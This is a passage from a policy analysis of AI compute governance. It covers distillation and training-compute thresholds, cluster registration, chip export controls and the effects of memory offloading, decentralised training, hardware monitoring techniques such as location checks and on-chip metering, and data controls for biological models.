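Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can match a teacher model with as little as about a tenth of the compute. In one of their examples, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, but in another, a model used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. The estimate of a tenth is partly based on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, which is not the same as the compute saved.

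They propose two remedies. One is to regulate every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student used. This would stop a company from training a powerful model in secret and selling only a smaller copy of it. California's law already deals with part of that problem, because it applies to developers when they begin training a frontier model, even if they never release it. But if the rule applied to everyone, it would also cover someone who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers. And it would miss the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

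The other remedy is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. An RTX 3090 would take about 1,050 years to perform 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student would still exceed the lowered EU threshold, because Alibaba's original training took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. But under the one-third rule, a person who made the same student at home would not become its provider.

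Any rule about distillation also depends on knowing where the training text came from. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on developers to report their own compute. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to avoid a threshold. Even a cloud company's usage records would not show whether a customer's training text came from another model, and someone training at home leaves no such records.

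## Rules that limit chips, memory and clusters

Training-compute thresholds apply to training runs, but other rules apply to hardware, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. For example, the United States has required companies to report very large clusters, and it restricts exports of fast chips. Most of these rules measure speed, which offloading does not increase. Offloading can more easily get around a limit on GPU memory, because it moves most of the data to host memory, which such a limit does not count.

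Limits on the speed of unmonitored clusters can support a training-compute threshold, because a very large training run on a slow cluster would take years.

### Registering clusters

Executive Order 14110 had thresholds for both training runs and clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes the cluster threshold as a requirement to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. That speed is the combined 16-bit peak of about 101,000 H100s or about 700,000 RTX 3090s. Running at half its peak speed, a cluster at this threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The order is no longer in force, and the EU and state laws have no similar threshold.

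*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules. Under the draft agreement, led by the United States and China, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

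Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because of how long training would take below that limit. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They would take 20 years to reach the EU threshold and 200 years to reach the American one.

Enforcement is another reason. The paper says governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. It also says the limit might still have to fall to eight H100-equivalents if algorithms improve, since 16 H100s can already perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, nearly as many as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

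The register would have little effect on hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. An RTX 3090 has about a seventh of an H100's peak speed, so someone would need 112 RTX 3090s to exceed the limit. At MegaTrain's measured speed, one card would take more than ten years to perform even 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave such small-scale training unrestricted, which they consider probably low-risk as long as governments also restrict research into better training methods.

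### Limits on GPU memory

Scher and colleagues use speed as their main measure because they consider it more important for training than a chip's other properties, including memory. Rahman proposes that governments also require registration of any cluster whose AI chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to split a large training run among unregistered clusters. The draft agreement now includes this limit, so a cluster that exceeded either the speed or the memory limit would need to be registered.

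Offloading weakens the memory limit because the data needed to train a model no longer has to fit on the chips. In MegaTrain's largest test, the chip had about a tenth of the memory the model needed. Host memory supplied the rest, and the draft agreement does not count host memory.

Offloading makes little difference for someone with a single unregistered cluster. In a year, 16 H100s could train a compute-optimal model of about 65 billion parameters, which needs about 780 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. That is already below the memory limit. Offloading would make room for a larger model, but the cluster could not perform enough operations to train it well. The memory limit matters more when a developer combines several clusters, because together they can perform more operations. Offloading could weaken the memory limit in that case, although each cluster would still be subject to the speed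 limit.

Regulators could respond by counting host memory too, but they would need a higher limit. A typical server with eight H200s has about 1.5 TB of host memory alone, so under a combined limit of 1,280 GB its owner would have to register it, even though it has only half the speed that the agreement otherwise allows.

### What chip export controls measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips require an export licence. It introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim is to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its military, including chips for training AI models that help design weapons. The controls affect who can obtain hardware but do not limit the size of a training run.

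BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, a chip scores no higher for performing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. TPP also excludes speed gained by skipping multiplications by zero.

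Without skipping, the RTX 5090's advertised 4-bit speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second halves to 1,676 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 6,700, less than half that of an H100. An RTX 3090 has a TPP of about 2,270. Neither TPP depends on where the training software stores the model.

BIS treats consumer cards more leniently than data-centre chips. As it stood in November 2024, BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* allows exports of many controlled chips without a licence to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. This exception excludes chips in the fastest category if they are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter", so an equally fast consumer card can still qualify. Exporters who notify the agency must provide a data sheet or similar evidence showing whether the product is meant for data centres or consumers,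 according to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*.

Offloading weakens one practical reason for treating consumer cards differently. Their small memory used to make them a poor choice for training large models, and host memory can now partly make up for that. They are still slower than data-centre chips, and offloading doesn't change how a card is designed or marketed.

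### High-bandwidth memory

Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed very close to the processor. A control on HBM could restrict either how much data it holds or how quickly the processor can read it. Offloading data to host memory helps with the first restriction, but host memory is much too slow to help with the second.

A January 2026 rule on exports of advanced AI chips to China limits the speed of a chip's memory but not the amount. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that bandwidth here means the total rate at which data can move between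 the chip and its memory. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits.

Exporters must report how much memory is packaged with the chip, but there is no maximum. They must also show that exports will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States.

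BIS also has a separate export category for HBM. Host memory is a different product, so someone who uses offloading can store a large model without buying more HBM. But the GPU still needs fast memory for the layer it is processing.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a company in China could rent chips it was not allowed to import. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said it wanted its new rule on remote access to stop companies from getting around the export controls through data centres in third countries.

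The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another covered country, or to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The same applies if a data centre later changes its use of chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new control does not cover separately classified HBM.

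The limit on rented speed, 12 million TPP, is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At half their 16-bit peak speed, these chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's training-compute threshold, in about ten months. Reaching 10^26 would take more than eight years.

The limit also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A customer therefore can't stay below it just by renting from several linked sites. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, chips in different places also count as one cluster if they are networked to work together.

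### How offloading affects each rule

The table shows whether offloading changes the quantity that each rule counts.

| Rule | What it counts | Does offloading change this? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and state training-compute thresholds | Total operations used in training | No, apart from repeated operations, which the EU does not require developers to count |
| Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold (revoked) | Operations per second in a cluster | No |
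| Speed limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | H100-equivalents in a cluster | No |
| Memory limit in the same proposal | Memory on the AI chips in a cluster | Yes: training a model of a given size needs much less of it |
| US export controls on chips | TPP, with an exception that depends on how a chip is designed and marketed | No |
| January 2026 policy on exports to China | TPP and memory bandwidth | No |
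| November 2026 rule on remote access | Total TPP provided to covered companies | No |

### Pooling home computers

People could combine many home computers to reach a threshold sooner. Performing 10^25 operations in a year would take about 10,500 RTX 3090s at MegaTrain's speed, or about 3,000 RTX 5090s at half their 16-bit peak. Performing 10^26 would take ten times as many cards. These figures assume that pooling wastes no time, so a real project would need more.

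Volunteers have pooled more computers than this before. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first pool to exceed 10^18 operations per second, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). At that speed, a pool would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, above the EU threshold but below the American one.

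Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI training, because the work is very different. Volunteers' computers can run many protein simulations independently. In training, the computers all have to improve the same model, so they must regularly exchange their updates to it.

In the most common approach, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. Machines in a data centre usually do this after every training step, over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site take many steps before it shares its changes, which can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. When the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet, the sites combined their changes once every 38 minutes.

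Offloading eases the memory constraint on each machine by letting it work on a larger copy of the model than its GPU could hold. It does not make the GPU calculate faster or the internet connection carry more data. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token and has more changes to share, so offloading can make GPU speed and bandwidth more important constraints.

A large volunteer project would also be hard to keep secret, because it has to recruit thousands of people. Regulators might find it easier to discover the project than to decide who is responsible for the model. No single volunteer would use enough computing power to be a frontier developer under California's law. An organisation that coordinated the run might qualify, but some projects aim to work without a coordinator. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system had yet become fully decentralised.

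### Does decentralised training end compute thresholds?

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that decentralized training may undermine compute thresholds. He wrote the essay after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Ball already doubted that thresholds could last. As computing gets cheaper, lawmakers have to raise a threshold to spare small companies. But as training methods improve, smaller models gain the abilities that worried lawmakers, which is a reason to lower it.

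Decentralised training also makes large training runs harder to detect. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Ball points out that a developer could divide a training run among several data centres so that none supplied enough computing power to trigger the check. He does not expect leading American companies to do this, but worries about other developers.

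Ball uses "decentralized training" mainly for runs that one developer spreads across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The distinction matters because companies already train across data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, while Ball considers training on millions of personal devices unlikely.

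His argument is therefore stronger for companies than for home users. If a developer rents from several unrelated suppliers, each supplier's records cover only part of the run. Counting linked data centres together addresses this in principle, but Kryś and colleagues expect regulators to struggle to detect such runs unless cloud companies share information. Monitoring methods might help regulators detect them. The threshold still applies to the whole run, because splitting the work among sites does not reduce the total number of operations.

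Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. For the same reason, the paper concludes that export controls on chips will remain relevant.

So far, training runs over the internet have used much less compute than the thresholds. In 2024, startups trained models with about 10 billion parameters this way, and these did worse on tests than other models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues estimate that companies in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025. The companies aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year.

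The largest published run Rahman identifies that uses the main family of low-communication methods is Covenant-72B, from 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than 1% of the American one. One RTX 3090 would take about 500 years to perform that many operations. Covenant-72B matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and was trained on substantially less text. It is a clear advance on the runs of 2024 but still far behind the 2026 frontier.

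These runs are likely to grow. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI collected data on models trained with such methods and used it to forecast how far future runs could scale. A run would need about 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B to reach the EU threshold and about 210 times to reach the American one. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold at two illustrative growth rates. One of them, fourfold a year, is close to the rate that Epoch AI gave for pre-training at leading companies.

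| Growth in the largest internet run | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

A training run over the internet could therefore cross a fixed threshold within a few years, if growth continues and the methods still work at that scale. It would probably use many data-centre chips, since even 10^25 operations in a year would take more than 10,000 RTX 3090s. If leading companies also kept increasing their training compute fourfold a year, internet runs growing at that rate would get no closer to the frontier.

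## The case for and against monitoring hardware

Regulators have no practical way to notice a home computer training a model, so premise 4 is mostly true. However, the main proposals for monitoring hardware concern data centres, where a training run near a legal threshold takes thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity. Even there, today's monitoring tools work best when the company cooperates, and nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations for a regulator.

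### Four properties of computing hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it has four useful properties.

A large AI cluster is detectable. It contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a supply of power.

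Computing hardware is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

A regulator can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, but there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

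Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect who gets the chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties and don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of them. They also argue that a regulator should watch the development of models as well as their use, because a finished model can be copied and run on relatively few chips, and finding every copy would be extremely difficult.

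### Which properties a home computer lacks

| Property | Data centre | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes: large building, heavy power use | No: looks like any other computer |
| Excludable | Yes: the supplier or cloud company can refuse access | Only before the sale |
| Quantifiable | Yes: chips have known speeds | Partly: the card's speed is public, but its use is not |
| Concentrated supply | Yes | At the factory, but not among shops and second-hand sellers |

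A home computer is therefore almost undetectable and has the other three properties only partly. Sastry and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and their first recommended safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing from regulation.

Compute is still partly quantifiable because a regulator can calculate the most operations a card could perform from its specifications, without seeing the computer or knowing who owns it. An RTX 3090 has a nominal peak of 142 TFLOPS, so it can perform at most about 4.5 × 10^21 operations a year and would take more than 2,200 years to reach the EU threshold. Premise 4 therefore does little to show that someone could secretly cross a threshold at home. It matters more for capable models that people can make with far fewer operations, mainly by fine-tuning.

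### Monitoring techniques and their readiness

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by purpose. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify a developer's claims, and seven enforce rules. Ansari also rates how ready each one is, from deployable now to speculative. The table covers the main monitoring techniques and physical inspection, which Ansari classes as verification.

| Technique | What it shows | Readiness | Would it reveal training at home? |
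|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips rented and hours used | Deployable now | No |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near term | No |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if users cooperate | Only with access to the computer |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady electricity use | Deployable now for large sites | No |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term in software | No |
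| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performs | Needs research and development | Only on future cards with a meter |
| Physical inspection | What hardware is on the site | Deployable now | Only by entering the home |

Cloud companies already keep billing records. With identity checks, they would also record who owns a customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for, much as banks do with new clients. In one proposal that Ansari describes, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. They could do this without looking at the customer's code or data, but a customer could still divide the work among several companies.

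These records also leave out companies that train on their own chips, as some of the largest AI developers do. No outside supplier can confirm their total training compute, just as none can confirm a home user's. But unlike with home users, a regulator knows who the large companies are and can demand records from them.

Workload classification distinguishes computing jobs by their patterns of power use, network traffic, and activity in a chip's cores and memory. In one set of tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the users weren't hiding anything. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when users disguise a training run. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies.

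Power monitoring requires less cooperation because utilities already meter large buildings. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, without more information.

On-chip metering would come closest to measuring what the laws count. Ansari compares three designs:

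- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each track a usage allowance. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily than thousands of scattered blocks, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
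- Regulators could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware and their designers meant them for debugging.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop monitoring hardware, and that chips containing it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the work began in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

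Ansari concludes that the least mature techniques are the ones an international treaty would need most, because rival countries cannot simply trust each other's records. A government enforcing its own law has an easier task because it can send inspectors, punish false statements and order a company to hand over records.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on the location of exported chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make companies track advanced AI chips after export, either by following their location or by checking inventories. The aim is to catch chips that smugglers divert to places such as China.

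In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, his was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December this one was not yet law.

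The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this text and explains that the department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move chips, and that the text does not ask for surprise audits instead. The requirement applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not cover a card that someone buys in an American shop and uses at home.

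A location check works by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because nothing travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

The chip's maximum distance from the server is half the signal's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. A reply after two milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Real signals travel more slowly and wait in network equipment, so the chip is usually much closer than this maximum. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

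Nvidia already has software that does something similar. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and signal delay to assess where they are (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia has also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

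Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and that the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. It may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia, about a mile away across a strait, and it could not identify the house a chip is in.

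Nvidia's view of a legal mandate is less clear. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately they could build the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own tool weakens that objection for location checks, although a tool that works for willing customers might not stop a determined smuggler.

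Location checks support export controls and limits on clusters more directly than training-compute thresholds, because they show where a chip is but not what it is computing. A regulator who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the largest training run possible there, but needs other evidence to learn whether such a run took place.

### Company compute logs

Companies could supply that evidence themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their computing and regularly publish how they divide it among activities. Their aim is to let governments or the public verify a slowdown in AI development, in which companies would move computing power from research to serving customers. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power before the slowdown to 20% during it.

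Each log entry would give the GPU-hours a job used, the type of GPU and the time. For research jobs, it would also record who started the job and the code and data involved. The company would convert usage on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would then check what the company published.

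Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. A company might run experiments on computers outside the log or mislabel capability research. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure, but no company has tested that estimate. They also recommend that companies include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports.

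An auditor could use the log behind the published percentages to check whether a particular model had crossed 10^26 operations, by adding up the GPU-hours of every job that contributed to the model and multiplying by the chips' speed. The percentages alone would not show this. Regulators currently depend on the developer's own total, so these logs would help enforce the thresholds against companies that own their data centres, where cloud records are no use.

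Logs would do nothing about training on a home computer, because the user would be the only person keeping them. A company's log involves many employees, any of whom might report a false entry. An auditor can also compare it with the company's electricity bills and chip purchases.

### Objections and replies

Sastry and colleagues support monitoring, but they warn that it could threaten personal privacy, leak sensitive commercial information and concentrate power. They recommend monitoring only industrial-scale computing and developing techniques that confirm one fact about a job without revealing the rest. The H100 has a protected mode that could eventually do this by producing signed statements about what the chip is running. However, the versions Ansari reviewed did not yet work for jobs that use many GPUs, as every frontier training run does. For now, monitoring total chip-hours is a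 reasonable compromise for data centres because it reveals little about the work itself, but the same total for a home computer would show when somebody was using it.

The cost depends on the technique. Ansari cites an estimate that software-based location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, using a few dozen servers. That is less than $10 per chip if divided among the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's tool covers, while an H100 costs about $30,000. On-chip meters would need years of engineering, and physical inspections require trained staff at every site. These costs are easier to justify for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips than for a university laboratory or a household.

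Some critics worry more about security. A chip that accepts commands from a regulator could also accept them from a hacker who steals the regulator's keys. Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors, was designed for security but has been attacked repeatedly. An off-switch would be the most dangerous feature, and it would give the country that controls it power over everyone who imports the chips. But a regulator can count operations or check locations without an off-switch. One proposal would require several governments' approval for features that do need central control.

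Ansari adds that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors can find later, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. This approach requires inspectors to visit the chips, so it does not work for chips in homes.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because nobody knows how common they would be. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the activity it looks for is rare. Suppose regulators could apply a classifier to a million home computers, 100 of which were fine-tuning very large models, and it was right 95% of the time for both groups. It would catch 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag about 50,000 other computers, so only about one alarm in 530 would be correct.

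The same error rate would be manageable for large data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. If none of them were training AI models, the classifier would wrongly flag about seven, and inspectors could visit each of those. Regulators could reduce the number further by combining several signals, and they could treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation.

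New monitoring features also don't cover chips that people already own, such as the RTX 3090s in people's homes, which have no meter. Barnett is more concerned about data-centre chips, especially smuggled ones, which may not appear in any formal records. Tracking new chips at the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Defenders of monitoring can reply that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors could register the older chips there. But the number of chips inspectors miss matters more than the share they find, because a few thousand untracked H100s would be enough for a training run at the EU threshold.

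The last objection is that regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines as training becomes more efficient. This problem is worse because on-chip meters would take years to develop. They might be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest and the end of 2034 at the latest. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a training run that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 2.4 × 10^22 by the first date and 1.5 × 10^21 by the second. An RTX 3090 could perform the smaller number in about 19 months. Home users may not benefit fully from efficiency gains that companies achieve in large runs, so the calculation is pessimistic for regulators at that rate of progress.

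Sastry and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing which hardware the rules cover, and using compute-based controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Regulators could also focus on frontier models, which will still need large clusters, instead of trying to catch every model above a fixed level of ability. Ansari cites research showing that a metering limit low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of computing that pose major risks probably need other forms of regulation.

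### What it would take to notice one home computer

Suppose someone uses an RTX 4090 in a computer with more than 1.2 TB of host memory to fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters. A regulator could try to detect this in several ways, but none would work well.

The memory purchase is the most unusual part, because few households need more than a terabyte. A law could require sellers to report such orders. But people also buy large-memory machines for databases and scientific work, and a buyer could avoid being reported by collecting the modules from several sellers or buying them second-hand.

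Next, the owner downloads the model's 200 GB of files. A website that hosts models could record the download, but people who only want to run the model need the same files. The owner could also copy the files from a friend's disk. After that, the computer can work offline.

The electricity use would not stand out either. A machine drawing about one kilowatt in total would use 24 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as a small electric heater left on. BLOOM's training used about 150 times as much per day. To look for this steady draw, a regulator would need detailed meter readings from every home, which also show when people are awake or away.

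The clearest evidence of training is the data moving to and from the GPU. In each training step, the software copies 200 GB of parameters to the GPU twice and sends 200 GB of gradients back. Running a finished model with offloading also moves parameters to the GPU, but it returns no gradients. A monitor in the card's driver or firmware could check for this difference if every card had one and the owner could not remove it. It would be less likely to detect LoRA training, which produces far fewer gradients.

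Even a perfect monitor would show only that the owner was fine-tuning a large model. To find out whether the purpose was harmful, the regulator would have to read the training text, which might include private messages or medical records.

Monitoring home computers would be an intrusion out of proportion to anything the current laws could achieve. Someone who trains a large model on one consumer GPU normally has no duties under the EU's or California's rules, so regulators would be watching millions of computers to find people who were acting legally. The case for monitoring would be stronger if one home computer could produce a catastrophically dangerous model, but regulators would then have to find nearly every such computer, and the available techniques could not do that. If the owner publishes the finished model, regulators can examine it without having monitored the computer.

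By contrast, a frontier training run of 10^26 operations would need about 26,000 H100s running at half their 16-bit peak for 90 days. Sastry and colleagues put the power use of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would draw about 33 megawatts, not counting cooling.

| | Fine-tuning at home | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One RTX 4090 | About 26,000 H100s |
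| Cost of the chips | About $2,000 | About $780 million |
| Power | About 1 kilowatt | At least 33 megawatts |
| Operations | About 10^20 in a week, at the fastest speed measured with LLMQ | 10^26 in 90 days |
| Records held by others | Shop receipts, perhaps a download | Chip orders, building permits, electricity contracts |
| Duties under current thresholds | Normally none | Yes, in the EU and California |

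A regulator could find this data centre without monitoring any chips. To learn which models the company trains there and how many operations each one takes, the regulator would need logs, audits or inspections. These would also be intrusive, but they would affect a company that already has legal duties, and the regulator would know where to send inspectors.

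## Controlling data, research methods and model weights

Besides a graphics card, someone who trains a large model at home needs training data, software and usually a model that a company has already trained. Ansari considers all three harder to govern than computing hardware. But people at home can't use what a company or laboratory never publishes, however good their computer is.

A regulator could control the release of model weights (a model's parameters) more easily than data or research methods. None of the four current laws requires permission to release weights.

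| Input | Can a regulator observe it? | Can anyone withhold it? | Would a control reach a home user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only where a database records who has access | New data yes, published data no | Yes, for data that stays restricted |
| Research methods | Mostly after publication | Only before publication | Only for unpublished methods |
| Model weights | Yes, because a public release is visible | Only before release | Yes for future models, no for released ones |

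### A lower threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning the sequence of building blocks in DNA or proteins. The lower threshold ended when the order was revoked, and none of the four current laws has an equivalent. The EU and state laws cover only general-purpose models, so a model trained purely on proteins probably falls outside them no matter how much compute its training uses.

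A threshold that depends on data is harder to check than one that depends only on compute. A cloud company's records show how many chip-hours a customer used, but not whether the customer trained on proteins or English text. Because the lower threshold covers only models trained "mainly" on biological data, a model trained on 40% biological data and 60% ordinary text would face the higher one, even if it was trained on more biological data in total than a specialised model.

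Useful biological models can also be small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens of protein data. Training the largest took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations by the standard formula, less than 6% of the biological threshold. An RTX 3090 could perform that many operations in about six years.

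### Restricting data at the source

A regulator could instead try to keep the most dangerous data away from people who might misuse them. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

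| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses the data |
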